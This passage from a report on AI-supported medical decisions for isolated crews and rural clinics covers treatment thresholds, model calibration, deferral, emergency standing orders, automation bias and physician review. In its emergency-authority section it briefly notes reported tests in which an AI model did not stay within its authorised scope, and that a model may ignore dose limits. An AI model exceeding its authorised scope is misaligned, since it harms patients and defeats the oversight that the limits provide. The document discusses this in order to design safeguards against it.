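In the second row, using the last course takes 4 points from a future patient whether or not the present patient is ill, so H rises by 4 and B falls by 4. The threshold for the same drug should therefore rise as supplies run down.

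The formula also shows when another test is worthwhile. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derive a lower threshold, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and an upper one, above which the doctor should treat without testing. Suppose a test detects 90% of infections and correctly rules out infection in 95% of patients without one. With a treatment threshold of 6%, the test can change the decision only if the probability of infection beforehand is between about 0.4% and 39%. Outside that range, neither a positive nor a negative result would move the probability across the treatment threshold. The range is narrower if the test itself carries a risk.

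The threshold applies to the probability of a particular disease, not to the software's confidence in its most likely diagnosis. In the earlier example of pain in the side, the software gave a 90% probability of a simple kidney stone and a 10% probability of an infected, blocked kidney. That 10% is enough to justify antibiotics if the threshold is 6%. A system that reports only "kidney stone, 90%" omits the 10%, so it should also give a probability for each dangerous alternative.

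Planners need a separate threshold for escalation. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, which is about rural Burkina Faso, extends the idea of a threshold to decisions such as referring a patient to a higher level of care. Sending a message to Earth takes little effort, so planners can set the escalation threshold very low for a spacecraft. They have to set it higher for a rural clinic if referral means a day's travel and a day's lost income.

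### When the stated probability is wrong

A model is well calibrated if it is right in 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence. An overconfident model produces probabilities that are too close to 0 or 100%. How much harm this does depends on whether the error moves the probability across the threshold for acting.

With the antibiotic, the dangerous error is an underestimate. If the software estimates a 2% probability when the true figure is 10%, the crew withholds the drug, which lowers survival among such patients by an average of 1.2 points (0.10 × 30 − 0.90 × 2). An estimate of 90% when the true probability is 50% does no harm, because treatment is right at either figure. With the operation, that same overestimate is dangerous because it leads the crew to operate, which lowers survival by an average of 5 points (0.50 × 20 − 0.50 × 10).

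An average calibration score can hide both errors. Before anyone uses the 6% threshold, testers should count how many patients had the disease among those to whom the software assigned a probability of, say, 1% to 10%.

### Can language models tell when they are wrong?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that some models can judge how likely they are to be right to a degree, but not reliably enough for their stated confidence to be used without adjustment. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each and asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, at 90.4%, but ranked fifth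 for calibration because it was overconfident.

The gap also varied by subject, from 4 points for skin conditions to 14 for social and preventive medicine, so a threshold that works for skin conditions may not work for other subjects. The smaller versions of GPT-5 had gaps of about 9 points, which matters for sites that have to run a small model offline.

A harder test is whether a model declines to answer when it should. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 medical questions, replacing the correct option in each with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option in 38% of cases and GPT-5 in 19%. In a separate test with the original options, adding warnings that clinical details might be missing lowered GPT-5's average confidence only from 81% to 80%.

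GPT-5 looks better when its stated confidence is considered. When the right answer was missing, its average confidence dropped to 69%, and it was wrong with confidence above 80% in 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. Rejecting answers with confidence of 80% or lower would have caught about three-quarters of GPT-5's wrong answers, but only about a third of GPT-4o's. The test is somewhat artificial because the questions still contained all the original information about the patient. A model that picked the closest remaining answer may have been following the exam format more than misjudging the case.

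Other tests were less favourable. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, stated certainty was almost unrelated to accuracy (the highest correlation was 0.124), and Grok rated its certainty 10 out of 10 for 69% of its answers. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* notes that models typically state a confidence between 80 and 100, often in steps of five, perhaps because they imitate how people express confidence.

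Another way to estimate confidence is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers, though some companies do not give users access to these. A different method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used this method on problems that required unusual reasoning, and even the best models it tested were overconfident. Measuring agreement reveals random errors but not consistent ones, such as the triage program's wrong urgency level for meningitis, which was the same in all 20 runs.

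Larger models were better calibrated in that study and within the GPT-5 family, but larger size did not improve calibration among the open-source image-reading models in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026). Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones may do better, since GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence on dangerous triage errors.

Planners should replace whichever signal they use with its observed accuracy. If the software was right in 80% of the past cases where it reported 95% confidence, they should treat a reported 95% as 80%. If there have been only 20 such cases and all were correct, 86% is a safer estimate than 100%.

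### Answering fewer cases to make fewer errors

Under selective prediction, software answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. The idea goes back to work by the computer scientist C. K. Chow, which *GLiDE* (2026) dates to 1970. Coverage is the share of cases that the software answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *READY or Not* (2026) explains that learning to defer involves the same trade-off between how many cases are automated and how many errors occur among them.

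*GLiDE* distinguishes this kind of deferral from explicit abstention, in which a model learns to answer "I don't know". The site can change a deferral threshold at any time, for example before a blackout, but changing how often a model answers "I don't know" may require new training. A system can use both, as in the GPT-5 calculation above.

The table shows the trade-off for 1,000 invented cases. A remote clinician would get 5% of the unanswered cases wrong, and a caregiver alone would get 40% wrong.

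| Confidence threshold | Cases answered | Errors among them | Total errors if a clinician decides the rest | Total errors if the caregiver decides the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 133 (13.3%) | 133 | 133 |
| 70% | 900 | 88 (9.8%) | 93 | 128 |
| 85% | 700 | 38 (5.4%) | 53 | 158 |
| 95% | 400 | 8 (2.0%) | 38 | 248 |

When a clinician is available, the strictest threshold in the table gives the fewest errors, but it would send the clinician 600 cases, which may be more than one person can handle.

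Selective prediction depends only on the software's confidence, while learning to defer also takes into account how well the expert would do on the same case. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the software is trained to minimise its own errors on the cases it keeps plus the expert's loss on the cases it passes on. The software may therefore keep a difficult case if the expert would probably do no better, or pass on an easier one that the expert is particularly good at.

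### When there is nobody to defer to

Both methods reduce errors only if the difficult cases go to someone who handles them better than the software. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) points out that learning to defer usually assumes a human expert whose performance the system models explicitly. Without such an expert, as the last column of the table shows, the strictest threshold produces almost twice as many errors as no threshold at all, although it was the best choice with a clinician. The best choice is now 70%, assuming the caregiver does as well on difficult cases as on others. If the caregiver gets 60% of those 100 difficult cases wrong, total errors rise to 148, and it would be better for the software to answer everything.

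In the method that Saketos and colleagues analyse, the software can only accept its own answer or defer to an expert. When the experts' queue is full, it cannot defer, so it accepts its own answer however low its confidence is. This would be a poor rule for an isolated crew, who can also watch the patient, repeat a test or give a temporary treatment.

A system also has to detect when its expert is unavailable. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies experts whose availability and skill change over time, for example through workload or fatigue. Its simulations include experts whose accuracy drifts between perfect and random. For a Mars crew, expert availability is mostly predictable, so planners can prepare one set of thresholds for normal contact and another for blackouts. During a blackout the software also receives no corrections, so nobody can tell whether its calibration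 is getting worse.

Abstention can itself affect the person who has to decide. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American hospital clinicians to treat written cases of patients with severe shortness of breath. An AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For half of the clinicians, it withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to them.

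| Decisions where the AI's prediction was mostly wrong | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI shows its prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI withholds its prediction | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding incorrect predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without any AI. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the disease was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean that. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had, a comparison that Jabbour and colleagues call exploratory. The researchers knew the right answers when they chose which predictions to withhold. Real software would have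 to estimate which predictions were incorrect, and would sometimes withhold a correct one or show an incorrect one.

When the system abstains, it should list the conditions it could not rule out and give the next step. For example, "Pneumonia is still possible. Count the patient's breaths for a minute" is safer than "no recommendation". Crews should see such messages in training.

### Emergency authority

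When no clinician can answer in time, the system may need permission to take actions that would normally require approval. The surgeon grants this emergency authority before departure by signing a standing order with extra conditions. In the table's example, a pump gives a patient in shock a drug to raise blood pressure.

| Condition | Example | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Named trigger | Two devices show dangerously low pressure, and no reply can arrive within ten minutes | Activation by one bad reading |
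| Listed actions | Fluids and one named drug | Improvised treatment |
| Dose caps outside the model | The pump rejects any rate or total above the surgeon's limit | A wrong number from the model |
| Expiry | After six hours, or when the surgeon takes over | Authority that outlasts the emergency |
| Log | A separate device on site records readings, doses and reasons | Decisions that nobody can reconstruct |
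| Way to stop | A switch on the pump that works without the software | A caregiver who sees harm but cannot intervene |
| Offline operation | The model, patient records, drug tables and clock are all on site | Dependence on a distant server |
| Paper fallback | Printed steps and doses beside the pump | Loss of power or a software crash |

The caps and the list of actions have to be outside the model because a language model interprets an instruction such as "never exceed this dose" as it does any other text, and may misread or ignore it. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that one of OpenAI's general-purpose models had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. A pump with its own limit enforces it whatever command the model sends. But the pump counts only the doses it delivers, so the caregiver must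 also enter anything given by hand.

When the system's permission expires after six hours, it should no longer be able to start anything new or raise a dose, but the current treatment should continue and an alarm should call the caregiver. If the pump stopped at that point, the patient's blood pressure could collapse within minutes. For a similar reason, the stop control should first hand the pump over to the caregiver at the current rate, and turning the drug off should require a separate step.

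An action on the list can still be wrong for the patient. Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to challenge a request, or ask a person to check it, when it breaks no rule but is ambiguous in context. In the blood pressure example, the order could name findings that suspend the authority, such as visible bleeding or a dose that keeps rising without effect. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend stricter controls for tasks that cannot be undone. By that principle, one authority should not cover both an operation and a drug that wears off in minutes.

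Nobody seems to have tested these conditions together. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, reviewed 58 sources, only 12 of which were about AI agents in the strict sense. They propose human oversight, escalation, continuous monitoring and records for audit, but say their framework still needs to be evaluated in practice.

### Drills

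Garcia-Gomez recommends validating a system for Mars in computer simulations, on test equipment and in analogue missions, in which crews live in isolation on Earth. These trials are most useful when something goes wrong during a case, because that is when the limits have to work.

Trainers cut the connection after treatment has begun and check that the software's emergency authority starts at the right moment. A complete failure is an easier test than one in which messages leave the ship but never arrive, and the software keeps waiting for a reply. Trainers should also restore the link halfway through and deliver advice based on old data, to see whether the crew notices the timestamp.

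To test how the system handles bad sensors, testers can loosen a finger sensor so that blood oxygen appears to fall to 80%, or swap two patients' sensors. The system should ask for a second reading before it treats anyone. A sensor that sticks at a normal value is a better test, because a normal reading doesn't prompt anyone to check it.

**Missing supplies.** Suppose the stock list shows ten vials, but the locker holds two, one of them expired. The system should recalculate its plan and raise the treatment threshold if the drug is now scarce. The caregiver must be able to report the shortage quickly, even while wearing gloves and caring for a deteriorating patient.

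In at least one drill, trainers should switch the software off completely and leave the crew with the paper protocol. In other drills, the right response should be to do nothing, or the crew may learn that every alarm leads to treatment. Trainers should repeat all the drills after each software update.

Drills with people can reveal common failures but not rare ones. If a crew completes 30 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. Engineers can run thousands of simulated cases through the software and the pump overnight, so drills with people can test what a simulation cannot, such as whether a tired officer can find the stop switch.

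### The cost of limits that are too tight

A strict limit also harms patients. If a committee raises the threshold for the antibiotic from 6% to 50% to be safe, a patient with a 30% chance of infection goes untreated. This lowers the patient's chance of survival by an average of 7.6 percentage points (0.30 × 30 − 0.70 × 2). Across ten such patients, the expected loss is about three-quarters of a life.

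Harm from failing to act is easy to overlook. When the software withholds treatment and a patient dies of an infection, the death looks like the result of the disease, whereas the log shows exactly what happened if the software gives a drug that injures someone. A committee that expects blame only for deaths caused by the software's actions will probably set the limits too tight, so it should estimate the deaths from both action and inaction before it sets a threshold.

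Dose caps can cause the same problem. A severe allergic reaction sometimes needs a second injection of adrenaline, which a cap of one would block. A soft limit that the caregiver can override, with a hard limit above it, would probably suit such drugs better. If limits are so narrow that the approved system abstains in most cases, a nurse may also turn to an ordinary chatbot on a phone, which has no stock list, dose caps or log.

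Some limits can be looser than others. If a system adjusts oxygen using readings from a finger sensor, its limits can be fairly generous where supplies allow, because the oxygen is easy to reduce if it turns out to be unnecessary. An operation justifies strict limits. On Earth, a health service can start with tight limits and loosen them in stages as clinicians review results. A crew of four on the way to Mars may see one case of sepsis or none, too few to justify loosening the limits, so these have to be close to right before the crew leaves.

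## Dividing the work with the person on site

Limits determine when the software may act, but a person on site still has to examine the patient, give the drug and notice if the treatment is going wrong. The number of decisions that person also makes depends mostly on whether a clinician can answer.

### Who does what in four situations

This table gives a reasonable division of work for a patient who needs treatment within hours.

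| Situation | Observes | Decides | Acts | Can stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician in contact | Caregiver and sensors, with the clinician watching live | Clinician | Caregiver, with live guidance | Clinician or caregiver |
| Clinician answers late | Caregiver and sensors. The clinician sees old data | Clinician, if the patient can wait. Otherwise the caregiver, using the software and standing orders | Caregiver, or a device within preset limits | Caregiver at once, clinician only after the delay |
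| No contact | Caregiver and sensors | Software within its emergency authority, or the caregiver using the paper protocol | Caregiver, or a device within preset limits | Caregiver or a crewmate |
| Caregiver is the patient | Sensors and a less trained crewmate. The patient describes the symptoms | Clinician, if one can answer in time. Otherwise the software, within the same authority | Crewmate, one step at a time, or a device | Crewmate |

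A patient who is thinking clearly can also refuse treatment in any of the four. When the clinician is late or out of reach, the only person who can stop an injection in time may be the one who knows least about it. The standing order should therefore list signs that treatment must stop, such as a rash or trouble breathing.

Even a short delay disturbs teamwork. In a 2016 NASA study, Kintz and colleagues had three astronauts on the space station and 18 people on the ground do some of their tasks with a 50-second communication delay each way. Communication was worse and participants reported more frustration than in tasks without the delay. Interviews with the astronauts suggested that the delay caused the most trouble when the crew depended heavily on the ground. This is a reason to give a crew more authority as well as more messages.

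Levin and colleagues conclude that if the medical officer falls ill, the crew needs either a backup with similar training or a system that can support the others almost by itself. The second option still requires a person to do the physical work, so at least one other crew member should practise following the software's instructions. The officer should hand over early, because fever, pain and strong painkillers impair judgement.

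Little research covers teams whose roles shift like this over months. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers on people working with AI agents and found that few dealt with how such teams form or develop over the long term.

### A fever during two days without contact

In an invented case, a spacecraft on the way to Mars loses its antenna, and the crew expects the repair to take two days. Six hours later, a crew member wakes up shivering, with a temperature of 38.9 °C, and reports only tiredness and aching muscles.

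The medical officer writes down "unwell, not in danger, cause unknown" before looking at the software's suggestions. The software ranks a new viral infection first. The officer doubts this because the crew has met nobody new for four months. The software then recommends a full skin check, and the officer finds a hot, red patch on one shin where a strap on the exercise machine has rubbed. No sensor covered that spot, and the patient had not thought it worth mentioning.

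A skin infection is now the most likely cause, and a standing order allows antibiotic tablets for it. The software checks the patient's allergies and the stock. The officer compares the dose with the printed order and gives the first tablet at hour 7. The officer then draws a line around the red patch and writes the time beside it. The pilot takes the night watch so that the officer can sleep.

At hour 15 the redness has spread 2 cm past the line. The drug may be failing, but redness may also keep spreading for a day after an antibiotic starts to work, and neither the officer nor the pilot can tell which is happening. They can see that the patient is alert, drinking and no worse. The software recommends continuing treatment and lists three findings that would change the plan: confusion, two low blood pressure readings, or pain far worse than the skin's appearance suggests. Such pain can indicate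 a deep infection that needs surgery, which nobody on board can perform. The fever has gone by hour 36.

If the officer had been the patient, the pilot would have searched the officer's skin and given the tablets. The software would have handled more of the reasoning, but fewer treatments would have been possible, because the pilot cannot set up a drip.

### What people on site can and cannot check

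The officer's most useful contributions needed almost no medical knowledge. Someone at the bedside can look under clothing, smell a wound, and see whether a sensor has slipped or is on the wrong person. They can read a drug label or notice that a patient looks worse even though the monitor readings are steady. Software has this information only if a sensor captures it or someone enters it.

A novice cannot tell whether the right diagnosis is missing from a list, whether a faint shadow on a scan matters, or which of two plausible drugs is better. In the Oxford study, members of the public often failed to pick out the right suggestion even when a model had made it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify.

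*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes human research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase it. For example, it is easy to check a photograph of the pen line beside the new edge of the redness, but hard to check a paragraph about the likely bacteria.

Asking a novice to approve a diagnosis is weak supervision. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and a caregiver who can't judge the diagnoses rejects 5 of the 100 at random. On average, 4.5 of the rejected diagnoses will be right and only 0.5 will be wrong. The record will still show a human check, so the caregiver may be blamed for the software's errors. It would be more honest to record the diagnosis as the software's and have the caregiver confirm only the patient's identity, the drug, the allergies and that there are no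 signs that treatment should stop.

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 German doctors and nurses for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The interviewees expected AI agents to relieve them of routine tasks but to add the work of monitoring and verifying.

### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that the advice is wrong. People may act on bad advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

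One of the largest reported effects of wrong AI advice comes from mammography. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so they probably exaggerate the harm.

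Teaching people about AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, which scored significantly lower than the rest, NEJM Clinician reports.

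In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help, and wrong AI output turned a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one in only 12 of them (0.2%). Such harm was rare because the AI was wrong in only 120 readings. In at least 81 of those, the pathologist had also been wrong without it. That leaves at most 39 readings in which the pathologist had been right and the AI was wrong, and in 12 of them, almost a third, the pathologist switched to an incorrect diagnosis. An isolated crew should therefore not expect to catch the errors the AI does make.

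Time pressure and isolation may increase the harm from wrong AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found that wrong advice overturned correct first judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent but seemed to increase the loss of accuracy. Trainee general practitioners in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German interview study, thought that having few colleagues to ask made language models more useful and unchecked acceptance of their answers more likely, and a ship's officer has even fewer colleagues to ask.

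Inaccurate advice from a person can also mislead. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy under either label. A late message from a surgeon who has seen only old data could mislead a crew in the same way.

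According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so these percentages will not carry over exactly to a spacecraft or a rural clinic. The most dangerous failure for people on site is a confident wrong answer because, unlike a blank display, it does not prompt them to turn to the paper protocol. They need at least one check that does not depend on the software, such as a separate thermometer or a printed list of danger signs.

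### When people ignore good advice

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analyzed live emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. When the software detected a possible arrest, it showed the dispatcher a prominent on-screen alert in a random half of the calls and kept the alert hidden in the other half.

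Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They were no faster with the alert. The software had flagged all of these arrests, on average about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised them, so dispatchers missed 22 arrests with a correct alert on the screen. Because they already recognised 90.5% without the alert, it could have added at most 9.5 percentage points, and the result is still compatible with a gain of about 7 points.

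False alarms probably explain part of this. More than 80% of the alerts were false, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the software gave no reasons for its predictions. Yet following every alert would have increased emergency ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%. It might help to tell dispatchers in advance that about one alert in six is real and that they should respond to each one by asking again about breathing.

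Doctors also fail to use good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. In a trial with real patients, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's assessment. The doctors may have judged each case independently or paid the chatbot little attention.

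The Copenhagen software was out of service for about a quarter of all calls, and a dispatcher who saw no alert could not tell whether it was running. The dispatchers lost little from these outages because they ignored the software and worked as they always had. A caregiver who relies on alerts needs a visible sign that the software is running, because otherwise the absence of an alert could mean either that the patient is well or that the software is down.

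### Losing the skill to manage without it

Someone who relies on software for months may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting adenomas in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 experienced doctors in the study found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after.

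The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may have caused the fall. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

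Two of the study's figures are also reasons for caution. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the earlier 28.4%. This could mean that the patients or the workload had changed, or that the software only partly made up for a real loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but in a reply to letters they call the work hypothesis-generating.

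A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using similar software. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they had the software and 30.0% after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors found more while they had it, but the gain did not clearly last. The phases came in a fixed order over many months, so ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss of skill.

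Both results can be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without the software, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after the software is gone. A crew whose software crashes would at first be in the same position as the Polish doctors, so its first days without help might be the worst.

Neither study involved anyone like a medical officer with 40 hours of training, who has little skill to lose. That person may never acquire the skill, because the software always reaches the answer first. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people who received fluent help from a language model were confident that they understood, though they had learned the least.

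In a letter about the Polish study, under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that it is not harmful in itself for doctors to practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, but that it becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skill for when the tool is absent or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. A crew could practise by examining one healthy crewmate a month without the software.

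### Working methods for the caregiver

Just-in-time training teaches a task shortly before someone has to do it. Levin and colleagues recommend it alongside practice sessions and knowledge reviews, because officers will rarely see a real emergency. Russell and colleagues want lessons that fit the user's skill, and short prompts on what to do now, why, and what to expect next. They add that noise, pain, broken sleep and high carbon dioxide can impair thinking on a spacecraft.

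The ultrasound demonstrations on the space station support just-in-time lessons, because most of the astronauts got usable images after studying for about 40 minutes the day before. But there is no time for that when a patient is collapsing, so the crew should practise the few urgent hand skills before launch, repeat them during the flight, and keep just-in-time lessons for tasks that can wait. The software can free some of the officer's attention by managing the records, stock list and reminders, as Levin and colleagues propose.

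*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide before seeing the machine's recommendation. A novice may not have a diagnosis, but can first write down how ill the patient looks, what has changed and what is most worrying. But the order may not be decisive, since *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion first or second.

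Committing first also has a weakness. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes a pathology experiment in which AI advice that matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate reinforced the error. Even if the officer and the software agree, the crew should still look for the danger signs, because both may have missed the same thing.

Before a critical step such as an injection, the caregiver reads aloud the patient's name, the drug, its strength and the dose, and a crewmate compares them with the order. The caregiver must read from the label in their hand, since reading from the screen would only repeat the software's instruction. This check catches errors such as a vial that is ten times too strong, but not a wrong diagnosis.

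Both the software and the caregiver should state uncertainty plainly. The earlier chatbot experiment suggests that tentative wording alone may do little, so it is better for the software to also tell the caregiver what to watch for, for example, "Probably a skin infection, about 8 in 10. If the patient becomes confused, assume something worse." A caregiver who has not examined the patient's back should report "I did not look at the back" instead of "skin normal".

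### Handing the case back when contact returns

In Russell and colleagues' chest-injury case without software, the officer has to stop caring for the patient to work out what to do with late advice from Earth. A structured handover makes this less likely because the surgeon can base the first advice on the patient's current condition.

Some evidence for fixed formats comes from hospitals. Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23% after nine North American children's hospitals introduced a format called I-PASS, along with training. The study was a before-and-after comparison, and the doctors could question each other on the spot. A crew near Mars has to answer the likely questions in its first message. For the fever case, with hours counted from the loss of contact, that message might contain the following.

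| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Present state | Hour 48. Awake, 37.2 °C, pulse 76, redness shrinking |
| Events | Fever at hour 6, red patch found by hour 7, 2 cm of spread by hour 15, no fever since hour 36 |
| Treatment | Drug, dose and time of every tablet, and the number left |
| Who decided | The software, under the standing order for skin infections. The officer confirmed the patient, drug and allergies |
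| Not done or not known | No blood test. Nobody on board could rule out a deeper infection |
| Plan until a reply | Continue the tablets, next dose at hour 49 |
| Question | How many more days of treatment? |

The crew should also send the photographs and raw readings, and the surgeon should look at them before reading the software's diagnosis, because clinicians on Earth are susceptible to automation bias too.

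Messages that Earth sent before receiving the handover may arrive before its reply. The crew should keep to its stated plan until a reply refers to this handover by its number. In that reply, the surgeon repeats the main points and gives the time they take over the decisions. If that time is unclear, each side may think the other is in charge, and the patient may miss the tablet at hour 49 or get it twice.

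## Reviewing decisions after they have taken effect

When contact returns, the surgeon takes over the patient and must also check what the software decided in the meantime. A health service can have clinicians review every decision before it reaches the patient, every decision soon afterwards, or only a sample. Reviewing beforehand can stop a mistake, but the patient has to wait for the clinician. Reviewing afterwards removes the wait and still limits the harm if the treatment acts slowly or is easy to stop. Sampling takes the least work, but reviewers never see most of the mistakes, so it mainly measures how well the system performs overall.

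### Holding back advice until a physician has read the case

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's test of review before release. The test used guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of the conversational system from the Boston study. g-AMIE takes the patient's history by text chat but must not give a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. A physician reads the case later and decides what to tell the patient.

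One program takes the history much as the Boston version did. A second checks each reply for individual advice and can rewrite it up to three times before the patient sees it. After the chat, a third drafts a message to the patient and writes a note covering the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. The physician sees the note beside the full transcript and can edit the note before sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

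In the test, actors played each of 60 invented cases three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and 19 others rated the results.

Raters found no individual advice in 90.0% of the software's chats, compared with 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for the physicians. The software's questions covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms examiners listed for each case, while those of the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. The reviewing physicians approved the software's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases.

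Raters approved of the reviewing physician's decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, usually because the physician had not edited the note appropriately. The edits improved g-AMIE's list of diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that reviewers and raters partly disagreed about what the notes were for. They also found that reviewers consistently corrected details g-AMIE had got wrong. In one case, g-AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer who had only the note could not have noticed the omission.

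The study probably underestimates the clinicians' abilities, because they had no training in text consultations or in withholding advice. Even so, having a physician sign off on a decision makes someone accountable for it but doesn't necessarily improve it.

Reviewing a case took about 60% of the time that a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. A doctor who could complete six text consultations an hour could therefore review about ten cases. That would help a busy district doctor but would not end a shortage of doctors.

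A crew near Mars benefits mainly because the surgeon does not need a live conversation. But if the note lacks an important fact, each further question can take another 44 minutes. The reviewers in the study also wanted to contact patients directly but could not. During a blackout nobody can release anything, so the surgeon can only review treatment afterwards.

### How Doctronic's renewals work

Utah is trying to move in stages from reviewing decisions before release to reviewing a sample of them afterward. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive particular state rules for one company for a limited time, in exchange for data. The resulting pilots test supervision and have little to do with remote care, since the patients have pharmacies and can reach a doctor by video. They are useful here because the state has published the stages and some of the results.

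The best-documented pilot is with Doctronic, whose software had earlier matched clinicians' diagnoses in 81% of urgent-care consultations. The pilot's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

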